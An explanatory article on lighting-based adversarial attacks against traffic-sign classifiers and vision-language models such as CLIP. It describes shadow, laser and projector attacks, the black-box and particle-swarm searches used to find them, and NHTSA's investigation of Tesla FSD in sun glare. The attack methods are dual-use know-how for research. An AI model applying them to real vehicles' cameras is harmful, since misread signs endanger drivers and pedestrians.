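# Lighting attacks on vision systems: misread traffic signs and misled vision-language models

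## How cameras and recognition models depend on light

A lighting attack is the deliberate use of shadow, light or scene illumination to make a vision model give a wrong output. The attacker doesn't change the model's software and often doesn't touch the object. For example, people can still recognize a stop sign during an attack, but a model that previously read it correctly now labels it "speed limit". Researchers have aimed most of these attacks at the software that reads traffic signs for cars, and more recently at vision-language models (VLMs), which relate images to text and can label images, describe them or answer questions about them.

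Lighting attacks grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed on purpose so that a model misjudges them but a person would not. In the best-known early case on the road, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). Later attacks used light instead of stickers. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues projected a computed pattern that hid a stop sign from a detector in up to 99% of frames when the surroundings were not bright (*SLAP*, 2020). Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan used projected light to make a model read a metal stop sign as "Speed 30" (*Optical Adversarial Attack*, 2021). Duan, Mao and colleagues simulated a single laser beam across each of 1,000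 photographs that a model had labelled correctly, and changed the label on 95.1% of them (*Adversarial Laser Beam*, 2021).

### What a pixel records

A camera does not measure the colour of paint. Each pixel records the light that falls on a surface, times the share that the surface reflects, plus any stray light that reaches the sensor by another route. Exposure then scales the total, and the sensor cuts off whatever exceeds its maximum:

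recorded value = exposure × (light × share reflected + stray light), up to the maximum

Take a red sign with white letters, and look only at the green part of the light, of which the red paint reflects 10% and the letters 80%. Let the exposure be 1 and the maximum 100. (Real cameras also bend the brightness curve and adjust colour, which this sketch ignores.)

| Condition | Red paint | White letter | White ÷ red |
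|---|---|---|---|
| Even daylight, 100 units | 10 | 80 | 8 |
| Shadow, 20 units | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| Bright spot, 180 units | 18 | 144, cut to 100 | 5.6 |
| Glare, daylight plus 90 units of stray light | 100 | 170, cut to 100 | 1 |

A shadow dims everything under it by the same factor, so the ratio of brightness between the letters and the paint stays the same. But the shadow's edge creates a new contour. Where it crosses a white letter, brightness drops from 80 to 16, a step almost as large as the one between letter and paint, and a model that relies on edges picks up a contour that belongs to no sign. A bright spot also multiplies brightness, but only up to the maximum the camera can record. Anything brighter is clipped to that maximum, and later processing cannot recover the lost detail.

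Glare is worse because it adds light to dark and bright areas alike, which reduces the contrast between them. Halving the exposure in the last row gives 50 and 85, which removes the clipping, but the ratio is still only 1.7, compared with 8 in daylight. Exposure also usually applies to the whole frame, so reducing it to compensate for a low sun darkens everything else.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues use a fuller version of the same model for projected light. For every pixel, a 3 × 3 matrix describes how the surface turns projected red, green and blue into recorded red, green and blue, and a separate term adds the background light. The model also shows which surfaces are hard to attack with projected light. A bright red shirt is hard because its red value is already close to the limit, and a shiny apple is hard because it reflects the light, while projection works well on rough surfaces and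 fabrics. They add that most classifiers cope with a uniform increase in brightness, but light that falls on only some parts of an object disrupts them.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, compared shaded and unshaded areas in 400 photographs. Shadow reduced lightness to 43% of its unshaded value on average, while the two colour channels kept 99% and 90% of their values. The lightness scale follows human perception rather than light energy, so a drop to 43% means losing well over half the light.

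### Natural failures, arranged light and artificial light

A natural lighting failure is an error caused by ordinary light, without an attacker. For example, a low sun can shine into the lens and make the model miss what is in front of the camera. The main question about these failures is how often they happen.

An attacker can also use ordinary light, by casting a shadow on a sign or redirecting sunlight onto it. Sunlight and shadows fall on signs every day, and the attacker controls only where they fall. The remaining attacks add artificial light to the scene with a flashlight, laser or projector.

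Lovisotto and colleagues calculate that a 2,000-lumen projector can put about 2,000 lux on a square metre. Background light is about 500 lux in an office and 18,000 on a sunny day, so sunlight washes out the projected pattern. A cast shadow, which arranges existing light rather than adding artificial light, is strongest in bright sun. Zhong and colleagues also argue that shadows, unlike laser beams and projected patterns, do not look out of place or draw attention. That seems plausible but needs testing on human observers.

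An attack experiment tests a model under the worst light that a search could find. A 95% success rate therefore doesn't show how often stray shadows fool the model, which could be less than 1% of the time.

### From camera frame to sign name

Traffic-sign recognition has two stages. A detector scans the camera frame and draws a box around each sign it finds. The software then crops the image to that box, scales the crop to a fixed size and passes it to a classifier, which gives every sign type a confidence score and returns the type with the highest score. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, point out that only the camera can recognize signs, so lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, cannot correct a misread sign.

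Light can disrupt either stage, but Pavlitska and colleagues found in their survey that most published attacks target only the classifier. Much of this focus is due to convenience, because public collections of cropped sign images exist, and Eykholt and colleagues released two small classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, that later groups adopted as standard targets.

The shortcut makes the attacker's job easier. Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image by hand so that it matched the clean pictures behind their stickers. When they switched to partly random crops, LISA-CNN gave the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time, down from 100% in the lab with one of the sticker designs. It still gave some wrong label 90% of the time. Detectors were harder to fool at first. Pavlitska and colleagues report that two general-purpose detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, withstood the early altered stop signs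 when Lu and co-workers tested them. Lu's group later fooled a detector, but needed large, visible changes to the sign. A car also films a sign many times on approach, and Eykholt and colleagues expect it to take a majority vote over several frames, so one misread frame would not change the result.

The German set GTSRB, one of two image collections that recur in the sign experiments, started as a competition in 2011. Its images vary strongly in lighting, weather and distance, according to Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues in *The German traffic sign recognition benchmark*. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues also compared machines with people on an extended set of 51,840 images in 43 classes, and they note that people read most signs almost perfectly, even from a single crop. Ruhr University Bochum's *GTSRB dataset* page specifies one sign per image, with a border of about 10%, and 30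 training images of each physical sign. GTSRB therefore tests only classification. Ruhr University Bochum's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* is a separate, much smaller set for detection, with 900 images that each show zero to six signs.

The American collection, LISA, consists of whole video frames. UCSD's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* lists 47 sign types and 7,855 marked signs on 6,610 frames, some of them in grayscale. The smallest sign measures 6 by 6 pixels, which gives a model little detail to work with in any light. Because a few sign types dominate the set, Eykholt and colleagues kept only the 17 most common for LISA-CNN, which classifies 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN reaches 95.7%. The group had no German stop signs to experiment on, so they put American ones into its otherwise German data.

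### How CLIP labels an image

A sign classifier chooses from a fixed list of signs, whereas CLIP, a family of VLMs from OpenAI, takes its list of labels as text each time it is used. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector), and another, the text encoder, does the same for a caption. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart.

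The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To label a photograph, the user writes each candidate into a phrase such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP compares the image vector with every text vector. This is zero-shot classification: the model picks the best-matching text without any training on that set of labels. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the usual score as 100 times the cosine similarity s, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

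probability of label c = exp(100 × s of c) ÷ sum of exp(100 × s) over all labels

Suppose a photograph of a dog has similarities of 0.27 to "dog", 0.25 to "fox" and 0.22 to "cat". CLIP multiplies these by 100 to get scores of 27, 25 and 22, which softmax converts to probabilities of about 88%, 12% and just under 1%. If a change in lighting shifts the similarities to 0.25, 0.26 and 0.22, "fox" rises to 72% and "dog" drops to 27%. No similarity changed by more than 0.02, but softmax exponentiates the scores, so multiplying by 100 turns small changes in similarity into large changes in probability. An attacker has to find light that changes the image vector enough to shift the similarities by this much.

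Many larger VLMs contain a CLIP image encoder. LLaVA, for example, feeds the encoder's output through a connecting network into a language model, which can then answer text questions about the image, a task called visual question answering (VQA). If changed lighting distorts the encoder's output, the language model has to work from the distorted version. It may still answer correctly, because it receives more detail than one similarity score and can draw on the rest of the scene. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, optimise their lighting against CLIP and also test LLaVA-1.6, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP.

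Radford and colleagues list the traffic sign benchmark GTSRB among the tasks on which CLIP's zero-shot labels are weak. If CLIP misreads a sign under unusual lighting, that is therefore little evidence that the lighting caused the error, unless CLIP read the same sign correctly before the lighting changed.

### How the experiments keep score

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model errs, but papers calculate it differently. Eykholt and colleagues include a picture only if the model correctly read a clean picture taken from the same distance and angle. Zhong and colleagues divide by all images in the test set. The choice matters most for weak attacks. Suppose a model correctly reads 91 of 100 signs, and an attack makes it misread 10 of those 91. The success rate is 11% if the nine signs it already misread are excluded, and 19% if they count as successes.

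The definition of an error also varies. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. When the same attack is scored both ways, its untargeted success rate is always at least as high as its targeted rate.

In a digital test, researchers compute the lighting change on an image file. In a physical test, real light or shadow falls on a real object and a camera records it. An attack that works in one kind of test often fails in the other, as *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) notes in its review of earlier attacks. Gnanasambandam and colleagues show that the projector and the surface can cause this. When they projected a digitally computed pattern without correcting for either, the classifier still gave the right answer, and only the corrected pattern fooled it. Duan and colleagues report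 that attacks with real lasers succeeded 100% of the time indoors, on three objects against a black background, and 77.43% of the time outdoors.

An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was optimised against. Lovisotto and colleagues computed patterns on two public detectors, and these patterns also worked on Google's commercial image-recognition service in up to 100% of cases. The same group tried adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked examples with their correct labels. This stopped most of the attacks, but the model lost some accuracy on ordinary images.

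### How an attacker searches for the light

A classic digital attack adds faint noise to every pixel. A colour crop of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the attacker may adjust each one separately. A shadow gives no such freedom, since everything under it darkens together. Zhong and colleagues describe theirs as a triangle, which six coordinates fix completely. The laser beam of Duan and colleagues takes five numbers, for colour, angle, position, width and brightness, and Liu and colleagues use four for each light source: two for position, one for brightness and one for spread. (A projector lies in between, because its pattern can vary from point to point.)

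With fewer numbers to adjust, an attacker has fewer ways to fool the model, and Zhong and colleagues say they can hardly force a specific wrong label with a shadow. But a person could reproduce the result with real light, and a camera can pick it up from a distance at which faint pixel noise would vanish. The search is also small enough to run by trial and error.

A black-box attack uses only a model's outputs, such as labels or confidence scores. A white-box attack also uses the model's internals, so it can calculate directly which change would do the most damage. The black-box search by Duan and colleagues starts with a random beam, simulates it on the photograph and records the model's confidence in the correct label. It then slightly alters one of the five numbers that describe the beam and checks the confidence again. If confidence fell, say from 0.90 to 0.84, it keeps the change; if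 not, it tries another. It stops when the model's top label changes or the allowed number of steps runs out, and it restarts from several random beams because a single run easily gets stuck. On average this took 834 queries per image. Other lighting attacks use more sophisticated search methods, but they also work by trying changes and checking the model's scores.

Some of the errors have a plausible explanation. For example, the model classified a king snake under a yellow beam as "corn", and Duan and colleagues suggest that the colour of the light had become a cue for the model.

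Researchers can easily run hundreds of queries on a model on their own computer. A stranger at the roadside can't query the model in a passing car this way, and would have to search for an attack on a substitute model and hope it transfers to the one in the car. Pavlitska and colleagues describe an early version of this approach from 2017, in which Papernot and co-workers trained a copy of a sign classifier using only the labels it returned, then attacked the original with examples built on the copy.

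## Sun glare without an attacker: the US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance

Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating how Tesla's driver assistance performs in low sun, fog and airborne dust. The system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD relies on cameras alone, and NHTSA is examining whether the software recognises when they no longer capture the road clearly enough and warns the driver in time.

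NHTSA opened the case over four crashes. It learned of them through a standing order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. In one, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The other three cars were Model 3s, and one report alleged an injury.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002, the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. It gave its reasons in two summaries, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The summary that closes the first phase covers an estimated 2,410,002 cars. The one that opens the new phase covers 3,203,754, including the 2025 and 2026 model years. Both figures count all cars equipped with FSD, whether or not they had a problem. The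 number of crashes had meanwhile grown from four to nine.

### What degradation detection should do

Older Teslas had a forward radar as well as cameras. Tesla began to drop the radar in mid-2021 and, according to NHTSA, then developed a degradation detection system, which it sent to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is meant to detect when the camera images become too poor to drive by and alert the driver early enough to respond.

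NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines the alleged defect as FSD's failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". A camera's failure to see a car in glare is therefore not by itself the alleged defect. All cameras fail in some conditions, which is partly why FSD has a human supervisor, but supervisors can only help if they find out in time.

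A separate check on the images is necessary because a detector returns only a list of the objects it found. That list is empty when the road is empty, but also when glare has erased the contrast between a grey car and the road. The rest of the software can't distinguish these cases from the list alone, so it needs other evidence of trouble, such as the brightness and contrast of the image or a car that was detected a moment ago and is now missing from the list.

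The letter also excludes conditions that a vehicle can handle on its own. Wipers deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness, and NHTSA notes that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the sensor. However, lowering the exposure doesn't restore the contrast lost to glare.

At 65 mph, a driver needs a warning at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach a stationary car ahead, and earlier if the driver is looking at a phone. The car covers 29 metres a second, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 44 metres before braking starts, and then another 60 under firm braking before the car stops. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long the software takes to recognise the obscured area once it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD hands over control.

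Making the software more sensitive would produce earlier warnings but also more false ones. In a hypothetical case, glare disables the cameras in 10 of every 10,000 minutes of driving, and the software catches nine of those ten minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest. The driver then gets nine justified warnings and about 100 false ones, and will probably learn to ignore them. NHTSA is clearly interested in this trade-off. It has asked Tesla for its counts of correct and false detections, the thresholds that trigger an alert, and every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections or needless braking in poor visibility. It has also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Fewer false alarms might justify a gentler alert, but perhaps not if drivers then miss the correct ones, so the agency has asked for any tests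 of how the change affected drivers.

### What went wrong in the nine crashes

NHTSA says that in the crashes it has reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers during the first phase identified more crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD either missed the reduced visibility or warned too late. In each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. This is worse than a late warning alone, because the driver got neither an alert nor any braking for the car in front.

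Tesla has since updated the software. It started developing the update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 and one day after reporting that crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis is that the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls this a failing grade and says the update would have affected only three. The wording in NHTSA's summaries is less certain, and "may have affected" falls well short of "would have prevented". The estimate also comes from the company with most to gain from a high number. In March NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or to which cars, but it says the available data raise concerns about the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

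Press reports disagree about how many people were hurt. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, relaying Reuters, reports one fatal crash and two others with injuries. NHTSA's table lists two injury incidents, one injury, one fatal incident and one death. Two injury crashes besides the fatal one would mean at least two injuries, but the table lists only one. The table is consistent only if NHTSA counts the fatal crash as one of the two injury incidents. That leaves one death, one injury and seven crashes in which nobody was reported hurt.

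NHTSA lists fog, glare and airborne dust as the known crash scenarios, but it doesn't specify which applied to each crash in either its two summaries or the letter. *A Fatal Tesla Crash Shows the Limits of Full Self-Driving* (Bloomberg, 2025) provides evidence of glare in the fatal crash. It includes footage from the car, which was driving toward a low sun on an Arizona interstate when it hit a woman who had stopped to help after an earlier collision. The other eight crashes can't be matched to a scenario with any confidence, so it would be wrong to describe all nine as sun-glare crashes.

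The gap exists partly because Tesla keeps its crash data confidential where it can. On 9 March 2026, nine days before the upgrade, Tesla asked the agency in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) to withhold material it had marked confidential in a submission on eight reported incidents. Such requests are routine, and US law provides for them, but they leave outsiders with only summaries.

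The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. In a 2026 letter to the agency, Senator Ed Markey, a critic of Tesla's safety claims, argues that a crash severe enough to destroy a car's communications also stops it from sending any data, so the most serious crashes are the most likely to be missing from the data.

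NHTSA describes glare, fog and dust as relatively common conditions, and no document in the case suggests that anyone aimed light at a car, let alone redirected sunlight at a sign, as researchers have since done. The crashes support the claim that a camera system on public roads can fail in ordinary light with little or no warning. To cause the same failure, an attacker would still have to get light of the right strength into a moving camera at the right moment, and an account of a crash at sunset doesn't show how difficult that is.

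### The July request and what followed

The letter of 2 July has 24 numbered requests, and several are for measurements that outsiders have never had. NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect an object, and how far away it can classify one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. For each crash, it asks for the video, the speed at impact, the alerts the driver received and the time between the last alert and the collision. It also asks how many of Tesla's training and test images for degradation detection show fog, glare or dust.

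Other requests deal with what drivers believe about the system. The agency quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk, replying to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla also says, in smaller print on its website, that the driver must actively supervise and that FSD does not make the car autonomous. Both kinds of statement are relevant to the alleged defect, because drivers who expect the system to cope with a low sun have less reason to take over before an alert appears. NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had inhibited FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

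Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face penalties of up to $27,874 a day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that Tesla asked on 5 August for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and that the agency agreed the next day. The new deadline for those eight was 23 September. They include most of what would settle the technical questions: the data on each crash, Tesla's tests and analyses, the list of software changes, the design of the driver alerts and the material on a new way of processing camera data in glare. The other 16 answers were still due on 12 August.

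The investigation was still open in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), which reports on another crash. Shortly before midnight on 13 October, a Tesla drove into a closed stretch of Californian freeway and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, or that flares and emergency lights interfered with the cameras, so the crash can't yet be attributed to lighting.

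### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar

One of the eight postponed answers concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla submitted it during the first phase, and NHTSA says it appears "particularly relevant" to the changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. The agency wants the supporting test records, technical reports and internal messages.

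Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the document's title that it almost certainly contains Tesla's own proof that radar catches what cameras miss. Such proof would matter a great deal because it would suggest that Tesla knew of a safety gap and a way to close it. But nobody outside Tesla and the agency has seen the contents, and the title is weak evidence because it could belong to a systematic comparison or to one engineer's plea to keep the radar.

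In a public post that Jalopnik quotes, Musk argued for removing radar because vision had become so good that adding radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be the way to a general solution. In private messages to the editor of Electrek, Musk conceded that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said that no such radar existed. The editor replied that it did, and got no answer on that point. Musk also wrote in the messages that safety would probably be higher with vision alone than with vision and radar, by which he meant the ordinary radar of the time. Electrek now describes the exchange as an admission that radar plus vision is safer, which goes beyond the messages it quotes.

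Tesla's critics tend to give the noise argument too little credit. A simple automotive radar measures distance and speed well but locates objects coarsely, so an overhead sign or a bridge can look much like a stopped lorry. When the radar reports an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software can either rely on the radar, which sometimes makes the car brake hard for a bridge, or discount stationary echoes, in which case the car may hit a real obstacle.

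Radar did not prevent a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla Model S with a camera and radar was running Autopilot, Tesla's earlier driver assistance, when a lorry turned across its path. The car went under the trailer and the driver died. Tesla wrote in *A Tragic Loss* (2016) that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky, and Musk said at the time that the radar tuned out what looked like an overhead road sign. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents, concluded in 2017 that the lorry driver had failed to yield and that the Tesla driver had relied too much on the automation and paid no attention, which Autopilot's design had allowed. People often cite the crash as a case of light defeating a camera, but the bright sky was Tesla's explanation and is not part of the Board's finding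 on cause.

The case for radar is still strongest in sun glare. Radar sends out its own radio waves and measures their echo, so sunlight does not affect it, and its waves pass through fog and dust far better than visible light does. Jalopnik claims much the same for lidar, which is mostly right for glare but overstated for fog, because lidar also uses light and water droplets scatter it. Radar also easily detects a vehicle ahead in the same lane, which is what FSD repeatedly lost, because the vehicle is large, made of metal and usually moving. A pedestrian returns a much weaker echo, so it is less certain that radar would have prevented the one death in the case.

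Radar would not help a car read a traffic sign washed out by glare because radar, like lidar, cannot detect what is printed on the sign.

Musk reasons from noise and his critics from physics, but neither side has a published test of the same Teslas driving into a low sun with and without radar. The records NHTSA has requested might contain such a comparison, but they may remain confidential.

Tesla's answer to glare is a better camera signal. On an earnings call in April 2025, it announced a technique it calls direct photon counting. According to NHTSA, Tesla claims this eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Musk said it bypasses the usual image processing and works from the sensor's raw values. The idea is sound within limits. In the previous section's example of a red and white sign, stray light added the same amount to the paint and the letters, so the difference between them was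 still 70 units, as in daylight. If the sensor can record both values without reaching its maximum, software can estimate the stray light and subtract it.

But software can subtract only the average glare, not its random variation. The number of photons reaching a pixel varies randomly from moment to moment, and this variation grows with the total amount of light, so faint contrasts remain hard to recover. Where the sun drives a pixel to its maximum, the raw value is already cut off, and subtraction can't restore the lost detail. "Eliminates" is therefore a strong claim that needs supporting test results. NHTSA has asked Tesla for such results, a list of the cars that have the feature, and its view of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

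### How often glare defeats recognition

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars may not mean the risk is low, because the crash rate depends on how far those cars drove with FSD on and the sun in front of them. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would show how far they drove with FSD on but not how much of that was into glare.

Tesla's general safety figures don't show how well FSD handles glare. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Tesla reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions (those in which an airbag deploys) with FSD engaged. It estimates the US average at about 699,000 miles. The figure for Teslas driven manually with safety features such as automatic emergency braking switched on is about 2.1 million, which reduces FSD's advantage from roughly sevenfold to between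 2.4 and 2.7 times. All of these figures combine different lighting conditions. The FSD figures also measure the system together with its human supervisor, who may have taken over whenever the sun was low. A system could have an excellent average and still perform poorly in glare if glare is rare or drivers usually step in.

Research on traffic signs has come closer to measuring the effect of glare. For *GLARE* (2022), Gray, Moraes and colleagues collected 2,157 images of US traffic signs in strong sun glare from 33 dashcam videos. They built the collection to supplement LISA, the American sign dataset. They say that neither LISA nor GTSRB represents sun glare at all.

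They then tested several standard detectors and scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. A detector scores higher if it finds more signs, names them correctly and raises fewer false alarms. The version they used also takes into account how accurately the detector draws boxes around the signs, by averaging results over ten required levels of overlap with the true box, from 50% to 95%. A detector that scores 20 may therefore have found many more than 20% of the signs but drawn loose boxes around them.

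Detectors trained on ordinary sign images averaged 19.4 on the glare images. Training on glare images instead raised the average to 39.6, and training on a mixture of both raised it to 42.3. These detectors date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores are not a reliable estimate of what current cars can do. The gain from training will probably remain relevant for longer, since it suggests that much of the information about the sign survives in the image and that the detectors had never learned to use it.

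The LISA images, however, come from different cameras and roads than the GLARE images, and some are in grayscale. A detector trained on LISA and tested on GLARE faces a new camera as well as sun glare, and either could lower its score. Training on glare images helps with both, so the doubling doesn't show how much of the gain comes from handling the sun. Isolating the sun's effect would require filming the same signs with the same camera from the same distance, once with the sun behind the car and once with it in front.

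## Shadows cast on traffic signs

In 2022, Zhong and colleagues showed that a single triangular shadow is often enough to make a classifier misread a traffic sign. When they added shadows to image files, the attack succeeded on 98.23% of the American signs in LISA and 90.47% of the German signs in GTSRB. When they cast real shadows on signs and filmed them with a moving camera, the classifier misread at least 95% of the frames in every video. They attacked versions of two small classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, that read at least 99% of the clean test images correctly.

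### Simulating a shadow

To simulate a shadow on a photograph, the attack has to set where it falls and how dark it is. The shadow covers the part of the sign that lies inside a triangle. For the darkness, Zhong and colleagues convert the image to CIELAB, a colour space that gives each pixel a lightness L from 0 (black) to 100 (white) and two colour values, one for green to red and one for blue to yellow. Inside the shadow they multiply the lightness by a factor k and leave the colour values alone:

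new L = k × old L

They then convert the image back to red, green and blue. At k = 0.43, the average they measured in photographs, white letters with a lightness of 90 drop to 38.7, and red paint with a lightness of 40 drops to 17.2. (Added light needs a different model, because it can tint a surface or push pixels past the camera's maximum.)

This only approximates a real shadow, which dims the letters and the paint by the same factor. Lightness grows roughly with the cube root of the light, so in this example the letters keep about 14% of their light and the paint about 21%. Real dimming also weakens the colour values. At 14% of the light they should fall to about half, but Zhong and colleagues measured almost no change.

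The way software stores the image may explain this. The researchers excluded signs with an average lightness below 120, a threshold that is impossible on a scale ending at 100, so they were probably using the common format that runs from 0 to 255 and stores a colour value of zero as 128. In that format, a colour value of 40 becomes 168 and a value of 20 becomes 148, so halving the colour value looks like a drop of only 12%. Errors of this size may not affect a classifier, but they are a reason to give the filmed tests more weight than the digital ones.

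### How the swarm finds a triangle

The attack searches for the triangle that most reduces the model's confidence in the correct label, and it stops as soon as another label scores highest. It is a black-box attack that needs the model's confidence scores, not just the final label.

Zhong and colleagues first tried to estimate from the scores how a small movement of each corner would change the confidence, but the estimates kept exploding or vanishing. The researchers think this happened because the corners sit on whole pixels and each pixel is either inside or outside the shadow, so a tiny movement often changes nothing and a slightly larger one changes the result abruptly.

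They switched to particle swarm optimisation, a search method from 1995 inspired by flocks of birds looking for food. Each particle is one candidate triangle, described by the six coordinates of its corners. The program tries all the triangles on the photograph and records the best one each particle has found so far, as well as the best one found by the whole swarm. It then moves every particle partly towards both. In the usual version of the method, each coordinate changes like this:

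new step = w × old step + p × (own best − position) + q × (swarm's best − position)

new position = position + new step

The weight w keeps some of the previous movement, and p and q are random numbers redrawn each time so that the particles do not all follow the same path.

Suppose one corner of a triangle is at horizontal position 10 and its last step was 2. The corner was at 12 in this particle's best triangle so far and at 20 in the swarm's best. With w = 0.5, p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the new step is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8, which takes the corner to 18. The program updates the other five coordinates in the same way, then queries the model with the new triangle. If the confidence in "stop" is now 0.55 and the swarm's previous best was 0.60, the new triangle becomes the swarm's best and the other particles start to move towards it. If the confidence is higher than both the particle's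 best and the swarm's best, neither changes, but the particle still continues from its new position.

Particle swarm optimization can also get stuck in a local optimum, so Zhong and colleagues run the search up to five times, each time from new random triangles. Raising the limit to 100 runs increased the success rate on GTSRB to only 93.22%.

### Results on image files

The darker the shadow, the more often the attack succeeds and the fewer queries it needs:

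| Lightness kept in shadow | LISA success | LISA queries | GTSRB success | GTSRB queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 27 | 97.37% | 98 |
| 43% | 98.23% | 91 | 90.47% | 127 |
| 70% | 72.71% | 293 | 66.73% | 343 |

The query counts are averages over successful attacks. Even a faint shadow that leaves 70% of the lightness fools both models on at least about two thirds of the signs.

These success rates include signs that the models misread before the attack, but such signs add at most about one percentage point, since the models misread only 0.37% of clean LISA images and 1% of clean GTSRB images. Zhong and colleagues also removed signs that were already dim or in shadow. This probably matters more, because it means the results apply to well-lit signs.

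More complex shadows succeed more often. In a separate comparison, nine-sided shadows succeeded on 97.59% of GTSRB images, compared with 90.80% for triangles. Zhong and colleagues still used triangles because a shadow with many sides looks unnatural and is harder to cast.

### From image files to filmed signs

A triangle that works on one photograph may fail when the camera moves closer or the image blurs. Zhong and colleagues therefore test each candidate on the original image and ten copies with random changes in resolution, brightness, viewing angle, motion blur and shadow darkness. They minimise the average confidence in the correct label across all eleven images. A triangle that cuts the confidence to 0.05 on the original but leaves it at 0.90 on the copies averages 0.82, so the search ranks it below one that gives 0.30 on every image.

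They then filmed five signs with real shadows on them, one outdoors in sunlight and four in a dark stairwell with a flashlight as the light source:

| Test | Sign | Most common wrong label | Frames misread | Frames with that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, 220 frames | Speed limit 25 | Speed limit 35 | 100% | 95.91% |
| Indoors, 100 frames | Speed limit 25 | Speed limit 35 | 100% | 88% |
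| Indoors, 100 frames | Speed limit 30 | Speed limit 35 | 100% | 93% |
| Indoors, 100 frames | Speed limit 35 | Speed limit 30 | 95% | 71% |
| Indoors, 100 frames | Speed limit 45 | Signal ahead | 100% | 76% |

This is good evidence that the effect persists when the sign is filmed with a real camera, but the experiment is small. Consecutive frames of one sign under one shadow look almost the same, so the 620 frames amount to five trials. All five signs are American speed limits, and most of the errors replace one number with another, so the videos do not show that a shadow can keep a vision system from detecting a stop sign.

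The test also skipped detection, because Zhong and colleagues drew the box around the sign by hand in each outdoor frame. A car's detector might miss the shaded sign altogether, which would be a different and perhaps worse failure, or it might draw a looser box that shifts the shadow within the crop and makes the attack fail. The experiment can't show which would happen more often.

A real shadow also needs one strong light source, so the attack is weak under an overcast sky or where several lights fill in the shadow. The shadow shifts as the sun moves. When Zhong and colleagues simulated this on images of eight German speed limit signs, the misreading lasted from tens of seconds to several minutes. An attacker could time this for a busy moment, but a shadow from a fixed object would not fool cars all day.

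### Why voting over frames may not help

A majority vote over the frames recorded as a car approaches a sign works best when the errors are independent. If a model misreads 20% of frames at random, a vote over 30 frames will almost always give the right answer. But the same shadow is in every frame, so if it causes an error in one frame, it will probably cause the same error in the next.

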